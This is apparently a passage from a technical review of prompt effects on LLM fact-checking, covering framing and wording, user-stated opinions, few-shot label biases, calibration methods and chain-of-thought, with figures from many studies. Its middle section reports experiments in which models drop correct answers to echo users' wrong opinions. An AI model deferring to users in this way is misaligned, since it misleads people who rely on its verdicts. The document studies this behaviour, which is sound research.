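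People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the same bias and found that in English they tended to answer "no" instead, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A model that leans towards answering "no" will label more claims false when asked whether each is true than when asked whether each is false. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of claims and answers "no" 60% of the time under either wording. It will label 60% of the claims false with the first question and 40% with the second.

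A model's lean toward one verdict can affect its reasons as well as its answer. In *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024), ChatGPT received the same supporting facts with a statement and with its opposite. In one example, it accepted that the facts settled the matter for one version but found ways to deny the other, which was true.

The way a question is negated matters too. In English, "Is it not probable that…?" suggests that the answer is yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore pairs "Is it true that…?" with "Is it false that…?", which differ by one word and don't hint at an answer.

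*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses this sensitivity to test a verdict. The model explains the claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", both explanations will give Canberra as the capital if the model is certain of the answer. If it is less certain, the explanation that assumes the claim is true may mention only that people often mistake Sydney for the capital. The verdict deserves less trust if the explanations change with the assumption.

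Models differ in whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting claims. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) asked six models to label 999 claims as supported or refuted, without giving them any evidence. Mistral 7B chose "supports" 88% of the time and Qwen 2.5 14B only 25%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true and on false claims, was almost the same. Mistral scored 56% and Qwen 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

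Those figures mean that Mistral accepted about 93% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones, while Qwen accepted about 29% and 21%. The two models must have disagreed on more than 60% of the claims, even though their scores were two points apart.

### Restating the claim

De Lima and colleagues mainly studied how a claim is presented. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite about 192,000 claims, from FEVER and a related dataset, in five styles. In the consensus style, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." The sensationalist version described him as blasting onto the music scene. The other styles appealed to an authority, emotion or prestige.

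They then measured the average probability a model gave to "supports" when the claim was false. It was 0.53 with the original wording and rose to 0.57 with an appeal to authority, 0.59 with emotional language and 0.62 with an appeal to consensus. Prestige lowered it to 0.50 and sensationalism to 0.43. The model was a Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on 15,000 of these claims, so a model that has only been prompted may react differently.

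It's also hard to change only the style of a claim. The rewritten versions add that Vaughan is "legendary" or "renowned" and that Dallas is "vibrant". De Lima and colleagues used a second model to filter out rewrites that changed the main assertion, and it removed about 8%, but additions like these remained.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, claims from scientific papers together with the table or figure needed to check them. A language model had rewritten the claims in ways researchers commonly ask for, such as correcting the grammar, improving the flow, or making the text more convincing to reviewers or more cautious. In a separate test, the language model inserted a single word.

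Most of the rewrites had little effect on accuracy. F1 fell by a statistically significant amount for only two of the 11 models, and by less than 0.04 for both. However, cautious wording made every model more likely to answer "support". On claims that the evidence refuted, the average probability of "support" rose by 0.02 to 0.09. Inserting one cautious word, such as "approximately", raised it by 0.01 to 0.04.

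Some of this is reasonable, because "about 9.4%" is true in more cases than "9.4%" and so is easier to support. Four researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that 82% kept the original meaning, so some rewrites changed more than style. But the cautious versions also gained support when the table or figure contradicted them, where the extra leeway would seldom make the claim correct.

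Accuracy held up here even though the shifts in probability were about as large as in the test without evidence, probably because of how far the model's probabilities were from 0.5. For the largest Qwen model that Wu and colleagues tested, cautious wording raised the average probability of "support" on refuted claims from 0.20 to 0.26, which would still leave most verdicts at "refute". The Llama model's average started at 0.53, where a small shift in either direction can change the verdict. If that's right, wording matters most for claims to which the model already gives a probability near 0.5.

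### Adding the user's opinion

People often state an opinion when they ask a question, and a model that changes its answer to match is being sycophantic. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models for this with about 42,600 factual questions. They asked each question without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. They phrased the opinions in 21 ways, varying, for example, how sure the user was, whether the user claimed expertise, and whether the idea came from a friend, an article or ChatGPT.

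Every model followed the opinions to some extent. On average across topics, an incorrect opinion turned 19.5% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. A correct opinion fixed 53% of their wrong answers, so a model can look more accurate than it is if its testers tend to hint at the right answer. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, although the improvement mostly levelled off above 10 billion parameters.

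When the stated opinion was incorrect, the phrasing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, to 0.28, which is 0.29 below the score for the question alone. The next strongest phrasing attributed the opinion to an expert and lowered accuracy by 0.16. Claiming to be an expert oneself, warning the model that its answer would be evaluated, or telling it not to disappoint changed accuracy by at most 0.02 compared with the alternatives in the same group.

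The drop of 0.29 probably overstates the influence of "we". If a user has just said what "we" think, repeating it is a fair answer to "What do we think?" Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing may change the task. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" The expert phrasing caused the second-largest drop, so the drop for this version can't have exceeded 0.16. At least 0.13 of the original drop therefore disappears when the question asks for the model's own view.

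These questions had short answers, such as a name or a date, so the numbers don't carry over directly to verdict labels. A model may be easier to sway on a fact-checking label, because "half true" and "mostly false" are close in meaning and a user can move it from one to the other without contradicting any fact. Seo and colleagues found that some of the questions with the most easily swayed answers asked for a category, such as what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For these, a wrong suggestion could be a broader or narrower term for the same animal.

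Models can also make the opposite mistake and correct a user's belief when the user only wanted it acknowledged. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions.

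With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher on true statements than on false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. These results fit a model that answers whether the statement is true instead of whether the user believes it. When the statement is false, such a model answers "no", which is wrong after "I believe" but correct after "I seriously doubt".

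Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation by telling the models not to fact-check the statement. With this instruction, the models could mostly do the task, and their accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% across four expressions of positive belief. Telling the models that they must fact-check lowered it to 37%.

The same confusion could affect fact-checks of what someone said or believes. "The senator believes that the election was rigged" can be true even if the election was fair. If the prompt doesn't specify whether to check that the senator believes this or that the election was rigged, the model may check the wrong claim.

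### Asking for evidence on one side

A slanted request can also affect a verdict indirectly, by changing the evidence the model receives. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system that first has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article and then searches for real documents that resemble it. They ran three versions with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. The imaginary article had to support the claim in the first version, refute it in the second, and be balanced in the third.

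The searches returned noticeably different documents. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of documents that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. It was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions, and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. If two lists are equally long, an index of 0.42 means that each shares about 59% of its documents with the other, so Bakke and Heggelund overstate the difference when they describe about half of the documents as unique to each version.

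The verdicts changed much less. Compared with the original system, asking for support raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The other two versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so verdicts that switched in opposite directions would cancel out. One claim linked the politician Matt Gaetz to a company that paid for hospice fraud. The official label is "refuted", because the company was sold in 2004 and the lawsuit came in 2013. The refuting and balanced versions got this right, but the supporting version returned "conflicting evidence" and the original system returned "not enough evidence".

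When asked to write in support of a claim, Llama also refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), compared with two (0.4%) when asked to refute. For instance, it wouldn't write an article supporting the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so a request for support is usually a request for misinformation, which probably explains much of the imbalance. The count came from a search for phrases such as "I am unable to", so it also includes answers in which the model only said that it couldn't verify the claim. Both kinds of response leave a system that collects arguments from both sides with fewer arguments for the claim, even when a claim that sounds harmful is true.

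Bakke and Heggelund also asked the model for verdicts without search. It answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% for the full system.

### Voting across prompts

One way to deal with unstable verdicts is to ask with several different prompts and take the most common label. Liu tried this on a different task, sorting questions by whether the answer is a person, a place, a number or something else. Agreement between GPT-4o mini's answers to single prompts averaged 0.71. Agreement between the majority answers of groups of prompts was higher, at nearly 0.9 for groups of five and 0.95 for groups of ten. Using ten prompts improved accuracy by about 9% but took ten times as many queries. Some of the gain in agreement may be artificial, because groups of ten chosen at random from 20 prompts usually have several prompts in common. Liu doesn't report the effect of voting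 on the PolitiFact claims.

Voting across prompts can improve accuracy when the prompts make different mistakes. Suppose five prompts each judge a true-or-false claim correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right 68% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single prompt. On claims where each prompt is right only 40% of the time, voting with independent errors lowers accuracy to 32%. Liu warns that voting can reinforce a consistent error in this way, and the result will look more reliable because the prompts agree.

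Real prompts fall somewhere in between because the same model answers them all, with the same biases and gaps in knowledge. Voting over twenty versions of "Is this claim true?" can cancel out the quirks of each wording, but a model that leans towards "no" will do so on all of them. Adding "Is this claim false?" helps because a "no" to that question counts in the claim's favor. Shuffling the options similarly offsets a model's preference for a certain option number. If the user's opinion appears in every prompt, voting can't remove its influence, and the only remedy is to take it out before asking.

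## Few-shot prompting and the biases that examples introduce

The labelled claims in a few-shot prompt can change a verdict as much as the wording of the instruction can. They show the model things that are hard to put into an instruction, but their labels and even their order can bias it towards a particular answer.

### What examples can and cannot convey

Output format is the easiest thing to show with examples. In their 2025 study of PolitiFact claims, Sahitaj and colleagues put one example per label into the prompt, written as an earlier conversation in which a user submitted a claim and the model replied in the required format. The prompt in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* includes examples of questions a fact-checker might ask about a claim, along with the claim's verdict.

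Examples can also show where one label ends and the next begins. PolitiFact's definitions leave a lot of ambiguity between "half true" and "mostly false", and including a claim with each label reduces the ambiguity. But one example per label gives the model very little information about the boundary.

The labels of the examples also suggest how common each verdict is. If six of eight examples are labeled false, the model may lean toward labeling new claims false, which helps only if most of them are false. In the PolitiFact collection that Sahitaj and colleagues used, 29% of the claims were false and 14% true, so one example of each would make the two verdicts look equally common.

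Examples can't supply missing facts about a new claim. A model can't learn last month's unemployment rate from a labelled claim about a senator's voting record. Examples should therefore help most when the model already has the facts, or the prompt contains them, and the mistakes come from using the wrong format or confusing neighboring labels.

Sometimes the model copies a format that the researcher didn't mean to teach. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that three examples improved question answering and summarization for most models but lowered scores in maths and science. The examples contained only final answers, and the researchers suspect that the models copied that format and skipped their usual reasoning.

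### Frequent labels, recent labels and common words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured how much the choice and order of examples affect accuracy. They gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. Reordering the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54%, close to chance, to 93%.

They traced this to three biases. The model favors whichever label is most frequent in the examples (majority label bias). It also favors labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and this second bias can outweigh the first. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

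The third is a bias towards words that are common in the training data (common token bias). When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In fact-checking, this bias could make a model less likely to choose a label that is rare in the training data, such as "pants on fire".

Models newer than GPT-3 may be less sensitive to the choice of examples, but their accuracy can still vary with it. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging a claim against evidence. Across five choices of examples, its accuracy averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 8 points.

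### Correcting the bias with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the model's preference when there is nothing to judge. They keep the instruction and examples but replace the new claim with an empty input, such as "N/A". Any preference the model still shows must come from the prompt or from the model itself. They then divide it out:

> corrected score for a label = P(label | claim, examples) / P(label | empty input, examples)

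Suppose the model leans towards "false" on an empty input and, less strongly, on a real claim:

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Claim | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claim divided by empty input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Renormalised to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the verdict from false to true. The model gave "false" a probability of 0.60 with the claim and 0.70 without one, so the claim made "false" less likely. With these numbers, the correction lowers the cut-off for answering "true" from 0.5 to 0.3.

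Zhao and colleagues pick the label with the highest score after dividing, since renormalising doesn't change which label scores highest. They call the method "contextual calibration", but note that it isn't meant to match confidence to accuracy. So the 0.61 in the table doesn't mean that such verdicts are right 61% of the time.

"Calibrate Before Use" corrects for a model's bias toward particular labels by averaging the label probabilities it gives for three inputs with no content: "N/A", a blank, and a placeholder for a hidden word. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but it did little for the largest GPT-3 model on a test of whether one text follows from another. Accuracy on that test rose from 58.7% to 60.4% with four examples and fell from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight.

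### When the correction fails

An "empty" input isn't always neutral, especially when the model has to compare two texts. When Zhou and colleagues applied the correction to a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, PaLM 2-S's accuracy fell from 81% to 57%. The question and answer were both "N/A", and the researchers suspect that this match biased the model towards judging that one supports the other. An evidence-given prompt could have the same problem. If the evidence and the claim are both "N/A", the model may lean towards "supported", and the correction would then make that label less likely for every real claim.

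The label "not enough information" causes another difficulty because it is the right answer to an empty claim. Suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.8 on the empty input and gives "supported" and "refuted" 0.1 each. On a real claim, the model gives "not enough information" 0.6, "refuted" 0.25 and "supported" 0.15. Dividing these by the empty-input probabilities gives 0.75, 2.5 and 1.5, so "refuted" scores well above the other two, even though the model's original probabilities were reasonable for both inputs.

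Later methods replace the empty input. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words drawn from the texts to be labelled. On the question-and-answer task, Zhou and colleagues found that this version reached only 66%, still far below the uncorrected model. Their own method, batch calibration, uses real inputs without their labels. It averages the model's probability for each label over a batch and subtracts that average, on a logarithmic scale, from the score for each input:

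> estimated bias towards a label = (1/M) × Σ P(label | input i, examples)

M is the number of inputs in the batch, and about ten were enough. Across 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S had an average accuracy of 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with the empty-input correction and 74.4% with batch calibration.

The batch average mixes the model's bias with the real frequency of the labels, which is a problem in fact-checking because false claims often outnumber true ones. If 80% of the claims in a batch are false, an accurate model should lean towards "false", and subtracting that lean will push doubtful claims towards "true". Zhou and colleagues offer a version that tunes the strength of the correction on labelled data. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which covers models that don't write strictly from left to right, uses batch calibration only to locate the bias and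 doesn't recommend it as a practical fix.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, point out that many of these methods only move the cut-off between labels. That can't help much if the model tends to give true claims a lower probability of "true" than false ones. In their illustration, a two-label model with 30% accuracy gets no further than 50%, the level of guessing. Their method also learns a multiplier:

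> corrected log-odds = w × original log-odds + b

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities. Changing b moves the cut-off, and a negative w reverses the model's preference. The method estimates both without extra data by holding back some of the prompt's examples and having the model label them using the rest. This raised a Qwen model's accuracy with eight examples from 25% to 44% on a five-level scale of film-review sentiment. PolitiFact's ratings also form a scale, so the method might help there, but a handful of claims provides little data for estimating w and b.

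*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that all of these corrections need a fixed list of labels. They also need the model's probability for each label, which some commercial services don't reveal. A user of such a service can still balance the labels in the examples, run the prompt with the examples in several orders, and take the most common answer.

### Measured gains and losses on claims

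Sahitaj and colleagues compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. They prompted Llama models with one example per label and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a classifier with 395 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the largest Llama. Each model also received web search results. Accuracy was as follows, with ModernBERT's figures from the preprint:

| Model | Five labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
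| Llama 3.2 3B, few-shot | 32.1% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 33.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, few-shot | 40.5% | 58.9% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 39.2% | 55.9% |

The largest Llama, the 70B model, did slightly better than ModernBERT, and the two smaller ones did worse. The 70B model also led with two labels, by 73.4% to 71.8%. The published paper shows a wider gap on five labels, 0.357 against 0.317, and gives both scores as micro F1. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label, so if ModernBERT's accuracy was 39.2%, the 0.317 can't be its micro F1 and is probably its macro F1. The study has no zero-shot condition, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

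Vysotska, Chupryna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the in-context learning capabilities of large language models for misinformation detection*, did compare prompts with and without examples. They tested 13 models on 400 Ukrainian Telegram posts, half true and half false, which they had checked and relabelled by hand. These are the average F1 scores for detecting false posts:

| Prompt | Average F1 |
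|---|---|
| Direct verdict, in English | 0.719 |
| Reasoning first, in English | 0.773 |
| Reasoning first, in Ukrainian | 0.773 |
| Reasoning first, in Ukrainian, with examples | 0.792 |

The few-shot prompt beat the direct one by 0.073, but most of that gain came with the request for reasoning. The examples themselves added only 0.019. Seven models improved with the examples, three got worse and three stayed the same. For comparison, labeling every post false would score 0.67.

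Some of these changes reflect a shift in how readily the model calls a post false. With examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 caught 58% of the false posts instead of 68%, but the share of its "false" verdicts that were correct rose from 90% to 100%. Its F1 fell by 0.04. Half the posts were false, so these figures imply that its accuracy fell only from about 80% to 79%.

Serafeimidi's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2025), compared eight prompting strategies, six established and two new. Serafeimidi had planned to test a seventh established strategy, a debate between several models, but dropped it. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B judged 350 numerical claims from PolitiFact and 150 claims from HoVer, a dataset where checking each claim requires facts from several Wikipedia pages. All prompts included the evidence.

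Few-shot prompting was the most accurate strategy on HoVer for both models, at 65.3% for GPT-4o mini and 63.3% for Llama. Each figure is based on only 150 claims, so its margin of error is nearly eight points. Other strategies did better on the PolitiFact claims. GPT-4o mini reached 69.4% when it first had to classify how the evidence related to the claim, and Llama reached 58.9% when told it was an expert fact-checker.

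Serafeimidi also planted wrong labels with sentences such as "This claim is considered False". On the PolitiFact claims, the models repeated a wrong "false" on 38% to 73% of claims with six of the strategies. The rate stayed below 30% for both models only with few-shot prompting and with a strategy that breaks the claim into questions.

The layout of the prompts may explain this better than the strategies do. In the few-shot prompt, the planted label comes before all the examples, far from the claim it refers to. The question-based strategy works in two steps, and its final prompt doesn't include the planted label. A fairer test would put the label next to the claim in every prompt.

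Results from related tasks are mixed too. In *MuSciClaims* (2025), which tests claims against figures from scientific papers, any number of examples improved every commercial model tested on biology claims. But *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that three examples mostly didn't help Llama models decide whether sentences argued for or against something, and sometimes clearly hurt their performance. Researchers also use examples just to keep a test consistent, as *NumPert* (2025) does by showing models one true and one false claim when testing them on altered numbers.

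### Do reasoning models still need examples?

Strong models seem to gain little from worked examples, at least on maths problems, where *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that even high-quality examples gave them little or no advantage over zero-shot prompting.

Examples can also make a reasoning model perform worse. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of everyday rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.00 without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them. On competition maths, by contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that most models in the R1 family did best, or close to it, with one example, and that two or three often lowered the score.

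Of these studies, only the Ukrainian one tested how well reasoning models judge whether news is true. Examples raised F1 by 0.05 for OpenAI's o3 and by 0.06 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. For a newer reasoning model, clear label definitions may provide most of the benefit that examples used to, so it makes sense to test on a sample of labelled claims whether examples still help.

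### Choosing examples by similarity

A system can choose different examples for each new claim by picking the labelled claims most similar to it. A program converts each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the labelled claims with the closest embeddings and puts them in the prompt. The prompt for a claim about crime statistics would include other claims about crime statistics, which should show the model how fact-checkers treat a misleading choice of starting year.

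Examples chosen by similarity can mislead the model when a small difference changes the label. "Unemployment is at a 50-year low" may be true in one year and false in another, but the two claims would have almost the same embedding, and the model might copy the old label. If the collection contains a fact-check of the same claim, the example contains the answer. Accuracy then partly measures lookup, as it did when DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries that contained PolitiFact's verdicts.

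Choosing examples by similarity can also strengthen the label biases. The nearest neighbors of a vaccine rumor may all be false, so the prompt would contain only one label. Taking the nearest claim from each label avoids this but hides the fact that such rumors are usually false. The order of the examples also matters, because a label at the end of the prompt tends to have extra influence.

The empty-input correction also takes more queries when the examples change, because each new set has its own bias. With three empty inputs per set, labelling 1,000 claims takes 1,003 queries if the examples are fixed and 4,000 if they differ for every claim. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies the extra computation as an obstacle and proposes a way to estimate the bias with less of it as the examples change.

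## Chain-of-thought prompting and its effect on accuracy

Vysotska and colleagues tested models on Ukrainian posts and found that asking for reasoning before the verdict raised scores more than adding examples did. Other researchers have found smaller gains, no gain, or a loss. The effect depends largely on why a claim is hard to judge. Written reasoning can help a model that has the relevant facts but needs several steps to reach a verdict. It helps much less when the model lacks the facts, and the model may then invent some.

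### Why the verdict has to come last

If a model answers directly, the verdict comes from

> P(verdict | prompt)

If it first writes out some reasoning, the verdict comes from

> P(verdict | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose the claim is that a city's budget grew by 40%, and the evidence gives $2.5 billion for one year and $3.4 billion for the next. A model that answers directly has to do the arithmetic within the computation that produces a single word. A model that reasons first can write that the budget grew by $0.9 billion, calculate that this is a 36% increase, and then compare 36% with 40%.

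If the model writes "supported" first and only then calculates that the increase was 36%, the label stays as it is.

Putting the reasoning first can also introduce errors, because a mistake in the reasoning can lead the model to the wrong label for a claim it would otherwise have labeled correctly. This order lets the reasoning affect the verdict but doesn't ensure that it does, since the model might have given the same label anyway.

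### From "think step by step" to a checking procedure

The simplest chain-of-thought prompt adds one sentence to the instruction. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, asked models whether a statement was accurate and added "Let's think step by step". They then sent each model's reasoning back to it, followed by an unfinished sentence to complete with "true" or "false". This avoids searching for the verdict in a long answer.

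According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt "Let's think step by step" often helps less than handwritten examples of reasoning for the task. But Sprague, Yin and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that the two performed about equally well. By then, companies were training their models to write out reasoning, which may be why the examples added little.

A prompt can also specify the steps. 政野, 清丸 and colleagues (2026), in *LLMの生成テキストの真偽検証のための日本語真偽判定データセットの構築*, a paper on a Japanese fact-checking dataset, gave GPT-4o a procedure for judging a claim against a passage of text:

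1. Work out what the claim asserts.
2. Find anything in the passage that bears on it. If there is nothing, stop and answer "unknown".
3. Decide how that content relates to the claim.
4. Choose one of six labels.

The labels are fully, presumably or partly supported, fully or presumably refuted, and unknown. The "presumably" labels are for cases where a reader would naturally draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't state outright. These were the results:

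| Prompt | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and label definitions | 66.9% | 0.418 |
| The same with 6 examples | 65.0% | 0.402 |
| The same with 12 examples | 65.3% | 0.401 |
| The same with the procedure and 6 examples with reasoning | 70.4% | 0.459 |

Always answering "unknown" would be right about half the time. The researchers added reasoning to the same six examples they had used in the plain prompt, so the gain of 0.057 over that prompt doesn't come from better examples. They didn't test the procedure and the worked reasoning separately, so either or both could explain the gain.

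The procedure didn't help with every kind of claim. In the run that the researchers analyzed, GPT-4o got three right out of 33 claims that annotators had labeled "presumably refuted". It also used this label when the passage wasn't enough to judge the claim. For example, one claim was that Dostoevsky wrote *Fathers and Sons*, and GPT-4o counted the novel's absence from a list of some of his works as evidence against it. The claim is false, since Turgenev wrote the novel, but the passage doesn't show this because the list wasn't necessarily complete.

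### Splitting a compound claim

Many political claims contain several assertions, and a model can easily overlook one of them. In *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, Zhang and Gao (2023) developed the "hierarchical step-by-step" (HiSS) method for such claims. They tested it on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

One example is the claim that Donald Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes". Human fact-checkers rated it half true. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote that Trump had given speeches as president proclaiming his love of war, and it labeled the claim "true". It had no evidence for the speeches, and it did not address the part about nuclear weapons.

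With HiSS, the model first splits the claim into two:

1. Trump has expressed a love for war.
2. Trump has expressed a love for nuclear war.

It then writes questions about each part and states whether it is confident enough to answer them. If it isn't, the program runs a Google search and inserts the top result. For part 1, a search found a speech in which Trump said he loved war "in a certain way", but only when winning. For part 2, a search found only a suggestion that Japan might need nuclear weapons to defend itself against North Korea. Only part 1 is true, so the model answered "half true".

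A mistake on either part would have made this verdict wrong. If the model had read the remark about Japan as enthusiasm for nuclear war, it would have judged both parts true and answered "true". If it had been right about part 2 but missed the speech, it would have judged both parts false and answered "false".

Claims with more parts leave more room for error. Suppose a model judges each part correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim, as under AVeriTeC's rules. The model will label a true claim with four parts correctly only 66% of the time, because it must judge all four parts correctly. If one of the four parts is false, the model will label the claim "refuted" 93% of the time, because it avoids that label only if it accepts every part. This includes nearly 3% of cases in which it reaches the correct verdict for the wrong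 reason, by accepting the false part and rejecting a true one. Splitting claims into parts can therefore push verdicts towards "refuted" even if the model has no such bias when judging each part.

Zhang and Gao tested the method on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes (the RAWFC dataset) and from PolitiFact (LIAR). Each prompt included four examples. The F1 scores were:

| Prompt | RAWFC (3 labels) | LIAR (6 labels) |
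|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.485 | 0.270 |
| Chain of thought | 0.444 | 0.237 |
| Chain of thought with search | 0.492 | 0.254 |
| HiSS | 0.539 | 0.375 |

These F1 scores were calculated from the average precision and average recall, which can give a higher figure than averaging the F1 scores for each label. They can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the macro F1 scores from other studies.

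Ordinary chain of thought did worse than a direct answer on both datasets. When Zhang and Gao reviewed 40 of its wrong verdicts on RAWFC, they found made-up facts in 43% and important omissions in 60%. For HiSS, the figures were 5% and 13%.

Much of HiSS's advantage came from the search results. Without search, it scored 0.498 on RAWFC, hardly better than the 0.485 for a direct answer, and the test had only 200 claims. Leaving out the splitting step but keeping the questions and searches lowered the score by only about 0.015.

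### Weighing arguments for and against

A model can also write arguments for both sides, and a formula can then calculate the verdict from their strengths. In the system that Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, built, three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim. GPT-4o mini rates each argument on a scale from "uncertain", which counts as 0.05, to "certain", which counts as 0.95. The formula combines the arguments on each side and uses the difference to raise or lower the claim's starting score:

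> strength of a side = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …
>
> if support is stronger: final score = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)
>
> if attack is stronger: final score = start − start × (attack − support)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of that side's arguments. The system labels the claim true if the final score is at least 0.5.

Suppose a claim has two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.80 and 0.50, and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.65. The supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.90, so they lead by 0.25. If the claim starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.625 and the verdict is "true". But if GPT-4o mini first rates the claim itself "probably false", the claim starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.44, so the verdict is "false".

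Ng and colleagues tested both ways of setting the starting score on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. The claims came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, StrategyQA, which requires several steps of inference, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. With one layer of arguments, accuracy was:

| Method | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MArgE, every claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
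| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim first | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

Most of the accuracy comes from GPT-4o mini's own assessment of the claim. Compared with that assessment alone, adding the arguments raised accuracy on misconceptions, made almost no difference on StrategyQA, and lowered accuracy on the medical claims, probably because the small models had less medical knowledge than GPT-4o mini.

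ART, the system that Wadhwa and colleagues built, adds a step in which a judge model compares supporting arguments with attacking ones in pairs. The judge also rates each argument separately. The system converts the comparison results into scores and averages them with the ratings. The main experiment had only one argument on each side, so there was a single comparison. Under the paper's formulas, the winner of that comparison gets a score of 1 and the loser 0, so the winner almost always stays ahead after averaging. If the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict is essentially the judge's choice between the two arguments.

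ART did not consistently beat direct or chain-of-thought prompting in Wadhwa and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it did. When models judged their own arguments, ART was less accurate than chain of thought in eight of 12 comparisons. The smaller models did better with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, reaching up to 65% on MedQA, 71% on StrategyQA and 78% on TruthfulQA. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 76%, 81% and 82% on the same datasets when asked directly, without any arguments.

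These systems make it easier to challenge a verdict. A reader who thinks an argument deserves a lower rating can change the number and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with ordinary written reasoning. But the ratings still come from a model, and Ng and colleagues told theirs not to explain its ratings.

### Missing facts and missing steps

To see which tasks benefit from chain of thought, Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons between it and direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, scores averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

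"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the accuracy gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. Chain of thought mainly helped models carry out calculations and other formal steps. Having the model write out the problem for a separate solver program was more accurate still, so a claim that depends on arithmetic may be better checked with a calculator.

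Checking how a senator voted mostly requires knowing or finding the record, and reasoning can't supply a vote that the model never learned about. Reasoning can help more when a claim combines several facts, or when the evidence gives two figures and the claim is about the difference between them.

The two studies of argument systems provide a more direct test, because both also compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts on claims from the same three sources. The models had no evidence to work from. Averaging over the models in each study gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

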